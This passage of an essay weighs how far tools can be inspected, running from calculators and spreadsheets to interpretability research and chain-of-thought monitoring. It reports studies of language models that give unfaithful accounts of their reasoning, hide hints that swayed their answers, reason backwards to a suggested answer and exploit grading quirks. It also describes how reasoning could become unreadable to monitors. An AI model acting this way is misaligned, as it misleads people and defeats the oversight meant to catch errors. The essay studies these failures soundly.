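Edmund Husserl spent much of his career on what people lose this way. Woelert's *Husserl on symbolic technologies and meaning-constitution* traces the concern to Husserl's first book, *Philosophy of Arithmetic* (1891). Husserl thought that people can grasp numbers directly only up to about twelve and need signs beyond that. He thought written signs much better than spoken ones because they are easy to take in at a glance, stay in place while a person thinks, and are easy to rearrange by fixed rules. But once people are proficient with the rules, they can calculate without using the underlying concepts. Husserl accepted this for practical purposes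 but denied that it amounted to arithmetical understanding.

In his later work, Husserl called the process technization. Reasoning becomes a "calculating technique", and people become good at its rules without knowing what first gave the method its meaning. Writing makes this easier because it preserves results for readers who did not do the original thinking. Husserl believed that such readers could sometimes revive that thinking but usually accepted the written meaning passively. Every step of a written proof may therefore remain open to inspection even when hardly any reader can explain why its definitions are as they are.

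Woelert objects that Husserl dwelt on the dangers of notations and neglected how they help form ideas in the first place. This is a good objection for large numbers, because nobody has a direct grasp of 11,938 that the numeral could displace. Without some system of signs, there would be very little to understand.

Catarina Dutilh Novaes goes further and defends the loss of meaning as the main benefit. In *Formal Languages in Logic* (2012) she treats these languages as a technology that changes how people reason. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Many readers will accept "every bird lays eggs; penguins lay eggs; so penguins are birds" because penguins *are* birds. The flaw is obvious when "crocodiles" replaces "penguins". Written in letters, the argument becomes "every A is B, every C is B, so every C is A", and readers have no prior belief about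 that conclusion. Dutilh Novaes calls this removal of meaning "de-semantification", a term she takes from the philosopher Sybille Krämer, and argues that it protects reasoners from their own prior opinions.

The protection begins only once the argument is in symbols. Whoever translates it still has to decide what A, B and C stand for, and her beliefs can affect that choice as easily as they affected her judgement of the original. Even so, Dutilh Novaes is right that when rules ignore meaning, a stranger to the subject can check whether they were followed. This is easy to miss if we focus on Husserl's worry. An algebra teacher who knows no physics can go through a physicist's derivation and find the line where a minus sign disappeared. But in the terms used earlier for the loan model, she has the steps without the reasons, so she could not say whether the equations describe anything real.

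### The same sum on a calculator

A person who enters 36 + 59 on a pocket calculator sees 95 almost at once. Many such calculators store each decimal digit as four binary digits, so 6 is 0110 and 9 is 1001. The circuit adds these to get 1111, or fifteen, which is too large for one decimal digit, so it adds six more to get 1 0101. The 0101 is the 5 in the units place. The circuit carries the extra 1 to the tens place and adds it to 0011 and 0101, the tens digits 3 and 5, to get 1001, or 9.

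So the machine carries a ten, much as the pupil did. Charles Babbage considered the carrying mechanism the most important part of his Analytical Engine, a calculating machine he designed in the nineteenth century. De Cruz and colleagues quote his recollection that he "laboured incessantly" on this mechanism. The user of a pocket calculator never sees the carry and only needs to know which keys to press and how to read the display.

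If the display shows 85, the calculator's user has a harder time finding the error than the pupil who worked on paper. She may have pressed 49 by mistake, or the machine may be faulty, and on the simplest models the first number disappears from the display when she types the second. A desk calculator with a paper roll makes checking easier because it prints what she entered, though it doesn't print the carries.

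A calculator is therefore opaque to almost everyone who uses one, by the standard of the paper sum. But users can rely on other things, such as a public specification. The correct answer to 36 + 59 does not depend on the manufacturer, and anyone can check it with ordinary arithmetic. The manual matters more for longer entries, because 2 + 3 × 4 gives 20 on a simple calculator that works from left to right and 14 on a scientific one that multiplies first. A specification covers what the machine should produce but not how, so it provides less than Creel's functional transparency, which requires knowing the algorithm.

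The engineers know the calculator's algorithm, though, because they wrote it. They can explain why the circuit adds six when a digit sum exceeds nine, and a student of electronics can learn the reason in an afternoon. By contrast, nobody wrote a rule for carrying into a language model that answers the same question. An ordinary calculator user still has to trust that the engineers understood the design and that the factory followed it.

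She can also repeat the calculation. The same keys will normally give the same result, so this helps her tell a typing mistake from a fault in the machine. She can also estimate 36 + 59. Since 36 is a little under 40 and 59 is a little under 60, the answer has to be a little under 100. The estimate would expose the error if she pressed × by mistake and got 2,124, or swapped the digits of 59 and got 131. It wouldn't help if she typed 58 instead of 59, because the result, 94, is also a little under 100.

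### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Some of his results disagreed. He spent months ruling out his own program, the compiler and other parts of his computer, and in October he told colleagues that Intel's new Pentium processor was dividing wrongly. An engineer, Tim Coe, then worked out from the reported errors how the chip must be doing its divisions, and found one where the error was much larger:

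4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 = 1.33382045 (correct)

4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 = 1.33373907 (faulty Pentium)

The chip calculated each quotient a little at a time, taking each new part from a built-in table. Five cells of the table that should have contained 2 contained 0. Most divisions never used those cells, so the chip was nearly always right. Intel's staff had already found the fault that summer, but the company had not announced it. It now estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would get a wrong answer once in 27,000 years. IBM disputed the figure and stopped shipping computers with the chip. In December, Intel offered to replace every faulty processor, at a cost of $475 million.

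The protections that work for 36 + 59 were only partly effective here. Estimation could not catch the error, because 4.2 million divided by 3.1 million is about 1.35, and the correct and faulty quotients are both close to that, differing by only about six parts in 100,000. Repeating the calculation on the same machine failed too, because a faulty chip gave the same wrong answer every time. But that consistency also let anyone with a Pentium reproduce Coe's example in a few seconds, so Intel could not dismiss it as one mathematician's mistake.

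Users could detect the error mainly because division has a public specification, so the correct answer does not depend on Intel. A sceptic could multiply the faulty quotient by 3,145,727 and get about 4,195,579, which is 256 less than the number that was divided. The designers knew the algorithm, which was sound, but did not know that the table in the silicon differed from the one they intended. This is a failure of what Creel calls structural transparency. Their understanding helped mainly once they had a wrong answer to explain, because they could then trace it to particular cells and correct them, an advantage that a closed case does not take away.

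### The Reinhart and Rogoff spreadsheet

A spreadsheet is much more open than a processor, because anyone who has the file can click on a cell and read its formula. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90 per cent of national income had shrunk by an average of 0.1 per cent a year. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the paper to support cuts in public spending.

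Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's result for a course and could not. In 2013 he asked them for the working spreadsheet, and they sent it. The formula for the average covered rows 30 to 44, but the list of countries ran to row 49, so the formula left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

With his teachers Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, Herndon recalculated average growth as 2.2 per cent. The five missing rows accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Most of it came from years of data that the file omitted and from the way Reinhart and Rogoff weighted countries. A single year in New Zealand, when the economy shrank by 7.6 per cent, counted as much as nineteen years in Britain. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but defended the weighting and maintained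 that high debt was associated with slower growth.

A tool can be *inspectable*, meaning that somebody could follow its working, without anybody having *inspected* it. This spreadsheet was inspectable to its authors for three years, but they did not notice that a formula stopped five rows short. Other economists had a motive to check it but did not have the file. The person who found the error had both, and he was already suspicious because his own figures did not match. Nicely also began his search because of figures that did not match. Neither of them was routinely checking a tool that seemed to be working.

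The weighting also shows the limits of an open formula. Herndon could see from the file exactly how it weighted New Zealand, but he couldn't tell from it whether one bad year there *should* count as much as nineteen years in Britain, because that is a question about economics.

### Which parts people can inspect

| Tool | What its user can follow | What she has to take on trust or work out again | Who else can check it |
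|---|---|---|---|
| Column addition | The digits and the carries | The single-digit sums, and why carrying works | Anyone who knows the notation |
| A derivation in symbols | Each line and the rule behind it | Whether the definitions are consistent and fit the problem | Anyone who knows the rules, even a stranger to the subject |
| A pocket calculator | The answer, and on some models the entries | Everything between them | Its designers, and anyone who works out the answer another way |
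| A spreadsheet | Every formula | Whether the data and the choice of formula are sound | Only people who obtain the file |

A pocket calculator shows its user less of its working than a spreadsheet does, yet most people would be right to trust a calculator's sum over a stranger's spreadsheet. Millions of people use the same few operations, and any of them can check a result against paper, another machine or what they already know. By contrast, nobody knew beforehand what the average growth of heavily indebted countries should be, and until Herndon reconstructed the calculation, the only full working was in a file on its authors' computers.

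## What a trained model hides and how much can be recovered

Somebody typed every formula in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet, so Herndon could ask what its authors meant each one to do. A simple scorecard has the same advantage. Suppose a hospital ward uses this one to decide which patients a nurse should check every hour:

| Question | Points for "yes" |
|---|---|
| Has the patient fallen in the past year? | 3 |
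| Does the patient need help to stand up? | 2 |
| Does the patient take sleeping tablets? | 1 |

Anyone with three points or more gets hourly checks. Mrs Hall has not fallen, but she needs help to stand and takes sleeping tablets, so she scores 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. As with the simple perceptron that scored loans, anyone can see what decided the result. If Mrs Hall stopped taking the tablets, she would score 2 and no longer get hourly checks. The card doesn't show why a fall counts for three points, but her daughter can ask whoever wrote it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for using models as readable as this when the stakes are high.

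Now suppose the hospital trains a very small neural network on its records instead. The network uses the same three questions, with F for a fall, S for help with standing and T for tablets, each 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". It calculates two intermediate values and then a score:

A = 2F + 2S + T − 1 (or 0 if this is negative)

B = S + T − 1 (or 0 if this is negative)

score = A − 2B

A score of 1 or more puts a patient on the list. For Mrs Hall, A is 2 and B is 1, so her score is 0 and she gets no hourly checks. If she stopped taking the tablets, A would be 1 and B would be 0, so her score would be 1 and she would go on the list. For a patient whose only other "yes" is a past fall, tablets have the opposite effect and raise the score from 1 to 2.

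Perhaps patients who could not stand alone and took tablets slept through the night and rarely tried to get up. Or perhaps the records contained only a handful of such patients, who were lucky. The weights would be the same in both cases. Mrs Hall's daughter can confirm that the score is 0, but she can't tell from the formulas whether there is a good reason for it. She can at least work out the score of every kind of patient, because three yes-or-no questions allow only eight combinations, whereas thirty would allow more than a billion.

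### Why the weights don't supply the reasons

The training program, not anyone at the hospital, set B's weight to −2. It started with arbitrary weights. Then, many times over, it calculated a score for a past patient, compared the score with what had happened to that patient, and shifted each weight slightly to reduce the error. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post by Anthropic about its Claude models, describes the same situation on a much larger scale. Training produces strategies for solving problems, and these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

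The hospital also has no specification of what A and B are for. Intel's engineers could say that five cells in the Pentium's table were wrong because they had intended those cells to contain 2. Nobody intended B's weight to have a particular value, so there is nothing to compare it with. Individual weights are also partly arbitrary. If the hospital doubled every number in the formula for A and halved A's weight in the score, every patient's score would stay the same. So it makes little sense to ask whether 2 is the right weight for a fall without looking at what the rest of the network does with it.

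A third difficulty is that one unit can serve several concepts. A equals 1 both for a patient who has only had a fall and for one who only needs help to stand, so someone who sees that A is 1 can't tell which it was. This problem is much worse in large networks. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, explain that a single neuron in a language model typically performs many seemingly unrelated functions. Researchers think this happens because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it can't give each concept its own neuron. They call this superposition.

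Someone who prints out all of a neuron's weights is therefore probably looking at pieces of many concepts at once. Slowing the computation down, as Humphreys imagined, would not separate them.

### Extracting features and tracing their influence

Interpretability is research that tries to recover, in terms people understand, what a trained model computes. Lindsey and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that the company released in October 2024. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, sets out their method in full. In outline, it goes like this:

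1. The researchers train a second network to imitate the neurons of the original. It is built from 30 million "features", of which only a small number are active at any moment.
2. They look at passages of text that activate a feature and give it a label. A feature that is active mainly in passages about Texas gets the label "Texas".
3. For one particular prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the output. They discard the weak contributions and group similar features by hand. The resulting diagram is called an attribution graph.
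4. They return to the original model, suppress or replace a group of features, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the imitation, which could reach the same answer as the original model in a different way. When the researchers gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it correctly continued with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", though there was also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features in the original model, it produced "Sacramento". This result would be unexpected if the model had only memorised the sentence about Dallas.

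### How a language model adds 36 and 59

The researchers also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the sum from the previous section. They found two parallel paths, one for the approximate sum and one for the last digit. In the first, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a feature for "the sum is near 92". In the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

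The first path resembles the rough estimate of a calculator user, and the second uses a memorised table of single-digit sums. The researchers found no step that carried a ten.

They then asked the model how it had got the answer, and it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. When they traced this longer conversation, they found the same two paths as before. A faithful explanation reports what produced the output, so this reply was not faithful. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its way of adding developed separately as training gradually adjusted its weights.

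The reply's arithmetic is correct, and a pupil could follow it to check that 95 is right. It justifies the answer without explaining how the model reached it. Someone who only wants the sum may never notice the difference, but it matters more if she wants to predict when the model will go wrong. A fault in the model's approximate path could produce errors that no teacher would recognise, unlike those caused by a forgotten carry.

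The tracing also showed that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in texts that contained no sums, though nothing in the model's reply suggested this. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose year of publication, 1995, is the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

### How much the method explains

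Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This doesn't measure how much of the model they understand, because they chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. They also say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. One cause is that the method takes the model's attention (the part that selects which earlier words to draw on) as given instead of explaining it.

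Two of the researchers' medical examples show how uneven the results can be. In one, a woman 30 weeks pregnant had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. The model suggested asking about disturbed vision. The graph showed active features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the word did not appear in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about a loss of appetite, which would fit a gallbladder or bile duct problem. A doctor would recognise the model's original process as making a diagnosis and then choosing a question to test it.

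In the other example, a 45-year-old man had swollen ankles and had become short of breath over the past month. The model sensibly suggested asking about chest pain, but the graph linked his symptoms only weakly to the heart condition that question would test for. The researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing diagnoses. A doctor with a similar patient could not know beforehand which sort of graph she would get.

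The method can sometimes reveal what a model leaves out of its replies. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that another team at Anthropic had trained to exploit quirks in the system that scored its answers, and had penalised for mentioning them. One quirk was that poems scored higher if they ended with an extra verse about the poem. The researchers found a feature for these quirks that was active in all 100 chat prompts they tested. Suppressing the group of features it belonged to cut the probability that a poem would get the extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. This is impressive, but they knew what had been planted. An auditor of an ordinary model would have to search without knowing what was hidden, or whether anything was.

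The study establishes that some steps inside a commercial model correspond to concepts that people use, and that researchers can test whether those steps affect the answer. But Claude 3.5 Haiku is now two years old, and the study can't show whether newer models add numbers in the same way.

### Words that a model is ready to produce

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes a quicker method, which looks for concepts that a model could put into words, even if it doesn't. A language model represents each word or fragment of a word as a long list of numbers. Its layers change the list one after another, and the final version determines the next word. The researchers wanted to read the list before the layers had finished changing it.

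They took a thousand passages of text and measured how a small change in the list at one layer affects the final list, both for the current word and for later ones. The average effect for layer ℓ is a matrix, Jℓ, which translates a list at that layer into the form it would typically have at the end. If hℓ is the list at layer ℓ, their "Jacobian lens" calculates

softmax(W · norm(Jℓ hℓ)).

Here W is the model's own table for turning a final list into a score for every word in its vocabulary, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The result ranks words by how strongly this list tends, on average, to make the model produce them.

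When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the ranking at intermediate layers included "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried such swaps on 50 prompts that each required an unstated step. The answer changed as intended 54 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

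The lens also made the steps of a longer calculation readable. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the ranking in Opus 4.5 at successively later layers. Like a pupil's written work, the lens shows these results but leaves out the smallest steps, such as how the model added 4 and 17. To see those, a researcher would need something like the attribution graph for 36 + 59.

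The part of the model's activity that the lens can read never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance, a measure of how much the numbers that make up this activity differ from case to case. But it affects the model's answers more than that share suggests. In one experiment, the researchers split the model's representation of a concept into the part the lens could read, which accounted for 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping only the readable part for that of another item put the new item among the model's five most likely replies in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped only the remainder.

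Much of what a model does nevertheless bypasses the readable part. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the component for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Its ability to keep writing Spanish therefore did not depend on the component that the lens had found. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this division to the one between what people can describe and what their brains do unnoticed, such as adjusting their posture.

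Gurnee and colleagues list several shortcomings of the lens. It can identify only concepts that have a single item in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It shows that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are present but not how they are related. Some rankings make no sense to anyone, and the researchers cannot yet predict which tasks will use the readable part. Their main results concern Anthropic's own models, but people outside the company can apply the lens to any model with public weights. *J-Space*, a post on the Hugging Face website, works through a small example of doing so.

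One of their experiments bears on an easier way of looking inside a model, which is to read its written working. When they removed the ten strongest readable components at each point, the model got many more school mathematics problems wrong if it had to answer immediately. The effect was much smaller if it could write out its working first. They interpret this as evidence that the model can write down what it would otherwise have to hold internally.

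### Written working as a possible record

Stated reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text in which a language model sets out steps before or with its answer. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write such text at length before they answer. If this text shows how the model actually reached its answer, anyone can inspect the reasoning by reading it, without having to extract 30 million features from the model.

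There is a good argument that a model's written reasoning is sometimes the actual working behind its answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by about forty researchers, point out that nearly all leading language models use the transformer design. For each new word, information passes through a fixed series of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as text and then reads it. If a calculation has enough steps that each depend on the one before, the model therefore has to write down some intermediate results.

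When asked for 36 + 59, the model produced 95 before it gave any explanation, so the explanation could not have contributed to the answer. But text that comes before an answer can also mislead. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, when it is about 0.755. The attribution graph showed that the model got 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer, 4, by 5, the number it was about to multiply by. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written calculation arrived at those instead. When the problem used the square root of 64 in place of the cosine, the model wrote 8 whatever answer they suggested.

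In both cases, the written steps look like an ordinary calculation from question to answer. Checking the cosine would have shown a reader that it was wrong, but not that the model had worked backwards to get it.

### Do models mention the hints they use?

Researchers can test for this kind of omission without looking inside the model. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one option. Suppose a model first chooses B, then switches to C after reading that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. The hint presumably changed the answer, so a faithful account should mention the professor.

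In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether two reasoning models acknowledge what influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their main results. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Unfaithful accounts, which left out the hint, tended to be longer than faithful ones. Rewarding correct answers in training made the reasoning only modestly more faithful, and the improvement levelled off. When training instead taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

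For those two models, then, a reader who saw no mention of a hint had learned very little about whether the hint had mattered.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, all of them pointing to wrong answers. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The proportion of these in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference. The kind of hint made a good deal:

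| What the hint said | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The table omits a sixth kind of hint, in which Young moved the favoured option to the top of the list, because it changed few answers. The models disclosed hints least often when they resembled ordinary conversation. Few users will supply a stolen answer key, but many mention what they or an expert already think, and the undisclosed influence of such opinions is the most likely to go unnoticed.

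DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this test and 39 per cent in the earlier one. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his standard for an acknowledgement was broader. The overall rate also depended on the method used to judge the answers, with one method giving 69.7 per cent and another 82.6 per cent. The test may also be slightly unfair to the models. A model that switched to another option for an unrelated reason would land on the one the hint favoured about a third of the time, and Young would then count it as concealing a hint that had no effect. Percentages like these are useful for comparing models within one test, but not as a general rate at which AI systems tell the truth about themselves.

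Someone who sees only a model's final answer misses most of its acknowledgements of the hint. A rough keyword count found some acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young takes the gap as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. But it may exist simply because he had asked the models to select one option, and a brief answer leaves out most things.

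*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on standard test questions, where researchers had planted no hints. One sign of it is a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying it differently each time. For example, a model might give a well-argued "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse. Reasoning models were more faithful than others in this study, but not entirely faithful.

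The models Young tested include several from late 2025 and early 2026, so the problem had not disappeared by then. But results varied so widely between models that a good result for one is no reason to trust the reasoning of another.

### Useful but fragile

Korbak and colleagues argue that a model's stated reasoning is worth reading even if it is incomplete. An admission of cheating is useful evidence, although the absence of one does not prove that the model behaved well. Models that exploit a flaw in a test or manipulate data have often said so in their reasoning, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack". An automatic monitor that reads the reasoning can catch some of this misbehaviour before it does harm. Researchers call text monitorable to the extent that a reader can use it to detect misbehaviour.

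Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's written reasoning might be monitorable. On hard tasks, a model may need to write out its reasoning because of the way transformers pass information between layers. On easier tasks, it may tend to do so even when it doesn't need to. The first reason is stronger, since a tendency could disappear with further training. But even when a model has to write, only some of its reasoning is guaranteed to be in the text, and people may not be able to understand it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore measures both whether the text is legible and whether it covers the reasoning. It found that current models are typically monitorable on tasks they could not do without writing.

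Much depends on how developers train their models, and Korbak and colleagues describe several ways in which they could lose this window:

- If training rewards only correct answers, and there is much more of it, nothing keeps the reasoning in readable English.
- If developers reward the reasoning itself for being short or inoffensive, it may report less of what leads to the answer.
- The same weights usually produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to please people may affect the reasoning too.
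- New designs may let a model carry out long reasoning in its internal numbers, without writing anything.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2026) adds another cause, training that rewards something other than what the developers wanted. It also lists accidental use of the reasoning text in grading among the causes that now worry researchers.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a developer's report on its own model, and a decline from one model to the next doesn't establish a trend. Still, nobody can assume that reasoning will stay as readable as it was in the models Korbak and colleagues had in mind.

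Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers more than once before producing a word. In principle, this lets a model do more reasoning without writing it out, which weakens the argument that long reasoning has to appear in text. The safety researchers whom Fortune described as alarmed feared that other companies would copy the design and go further, until nobody could read the reasoning steps at all. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, urged the company to lead an effort to set an industry-wide standard.

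Korbak and colleagues neither recommend nor advise against companies showing a model's reasoning to every user. Users could report problems they found in it, but any embarrassing passage would become a legal and commercial risk, which gives the company a motive to train the model to write something that looks better. Training the model on readers' reactions changes what it will write next time.

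## Whether a tool must be inspectable to give knowledge

People rely on large trained models even though neither attribution graphs nor stated reasoning yet lets anyone follow one the whole way from question to answer. A dermatologist, for example, may photograph a mole and get the answer "melanoma" from a program that nobody can fully explain. Philosophers disagree about whether a correct answer gives her knowledge that the mole is a melanoma or only a belief that happens to be true.

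A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. To know something through a tool, someone must be able to tell why the tool's output supports the claim.
2. Nobody can do this for a trained model.
3. So the output of a trained model does not, on its own, give anyone knowledge.

The "someone" here doesn't have to be the user. A pocket calculator's engineers could explain its circuits, though few of its users could. The words "on its own" are also needed, because it no longer matters how the program reached its answer once a laboratory has examined the mole and confirmed the diagnosis. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that opacity is harmless where scientists can verify a model's outputs independently, but is concerned with cases where they treat the output itself as a claim about the world.

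Much of the disagreement is over what "tell why" means. The dermatologist might say that the output supports the diagnosis because the program was right about nearly all the moles in its tests. If that counts as telling why, anyone with the test results can do it, and step 2 is false. If she has to say what in this photograph indicates melanoma, step 2 is at least close to true, but it isn't obvious why knowledge should require this. The sceptic therefore has to show that a good record is not enough for knowledge.

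### Reliability instead of inspection

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs, even if the believer cannot say why. It fits many ordinary cases. A man who recognises his sister in a crowd knows that it is her, even if he cannot explain how he recognises her face. Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism applies this idea to computer simulations, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) extends it to medical AI.

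Durán and Formanek define their view by comparing two probabilities. Suppose that two programs have each calculated the right dose of chemotherapy for twenty patients, one because it is reliable and the other by luck. The reliable program is more likely to get the next patient's dose right. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't help an oncologist who has to choose between the two, since their records are identical. She needs other signs of reliability, and Durán and Formanek propose four:

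- **Verification and validation:** developers compare the program's outputs with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis:** researchers find out whether a result depends on the core of the model or on some accident of how they built it.
- **A history of use:** the program, and the methods behind it, have succeeded or failed before.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists judge whether the program and its results make sense.

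Durán and Jongsma give most weight to expert knowledge in medicine, partly because a program may be more reliable in one hospital than in another. They mention Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between a New York cancer centre and a hospital in Copenhagen.

They also argue that inspection would not achieve what its supporters hope. To make a skin cancer classifier transparent, researchers may build a second program that reports how features such as the size and colour of a mole led to the result. A doctor then needs a reason to believe this report, and if the second program is opaque too, she is no better off. This objection is fair against attractive heat maps but less convincing against methods that test their reports on the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced the Texas features and got "Sacramento".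 Validation also relies on labels that need checking, because doctors may have mislabelled some of the test photographs.

Durán and Jongsma are closer to the supporters of inspection than they first appear. They introduce computational reliabilism as a view that does not require transparency, but later add transparency to the list of indicators and call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

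In 2019 the ethicist Alex John London argued that doctors should care more about whether a computer program is accurate in careful tests than about whether anyone can explain it. One of his reasons was that medical theories about causes have often been incomplete or wrong. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still aren't sure why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. They had good reason to prescribe both drugs because patients who took them got better more often.

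The comparison with aspirin shows that doctors don't have to understand everything they use. But a trial of aspirin supports giving it to the next patient because the drug is the same substance each time and human bodies are very similar in the ways that matter. A trial of a program supports its next answer only if the next photograph is similar in the relevant ways to those in the trial, and when the program is opaque, there may be no one who knows what those ways are.

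### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a hospital tests the skin program on 300 photographs, chosen at random from its patients, and the program makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent of one another, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1 per cent, this is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

A program with a 1 per cent failure rate would pass all 300 tests slightly less than 5 per cent of the time, and a worse program would pass even less often. So the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. To lower this limit to one failure in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

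The limit applies only to cases like those tested. Suppose one patient in 300 has a suspicious mark under a fingernail, and the program is wrong about every one of them. Its overall failure rate could be 0.33 per cent, which is below the limit, and there is a 37 per cent chance that the 300 tests include no such patient. The calculation is correct, but a patient with a mark under her fingernail should not rely on the program. If the hospital buys a different camera or starts to see patients from another region, even the overall figure may no longer hold.

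The tests are also weaker evidence if the developers used them to choose the program. If they had 20 candidates, each with a failure rate of 1 per cent and unrelated mistakes, the chance that at least one would pass all 300 tests would be about 63 per cent. A hospital that saw only the chosen program's clean record would overestimate its reliability.

Duede describes further problems with relying on a tool's record. Training can produce several models that do equally well on test data but behave differently in use, which researchers call underspecification. In many fields, unusual cases are also much more common than a bell curve would suggest, so even a large test leaves out many of them. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, gives an example that no ordinary test would include. Researchers designed a small, round, brightly coloured patch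 that anyone could print and place in a scene. The patch made image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster, and the researchers were not entirely sure why.

Duede concludes that a record alone can't justify believing that a deep learning model is reliable. This conclusion seems too strong. As long as the hospital's patients and equipment stay the same, the limit of 1 per cent is sound, whatever goes on inside the program. But the hospital can't learn from the record which changes would make the program unsafe to keep using.

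### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys argued against reliabilism that a single error can matter more than its effect on an average. Suppose a face recognition program has identified thousands of suspects correctly and then wrongly places an innocent person at the scene of a murder. Its success rate has hardly changed, but Humphreys thought that such a serious error could stop people regarding the program as a source of knowledge. Durán (2025) takes this to be a real difficulty and tries to answer it in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*.

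One of his examples is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance software included parts that engineers had written for Ariane 4. Those parts had worked on the earlier rocket, which flew differently. During the Ariane 5 flight, a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity exceeded 32,767, the largest value the software could store for it, and about 37 seconds after launch the rocket left its course and destroyed itself.

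Durán traces such errors to the grounds on which people had judged an algorithm reliable, or else to simple bad luck. He proposes a different response to each kind of failure:

| What went wrong | Durán's example | His proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A chance fault occurred | A one-off miscalculation | Run the program again, and suspect a deeper fault only if the error recurs |
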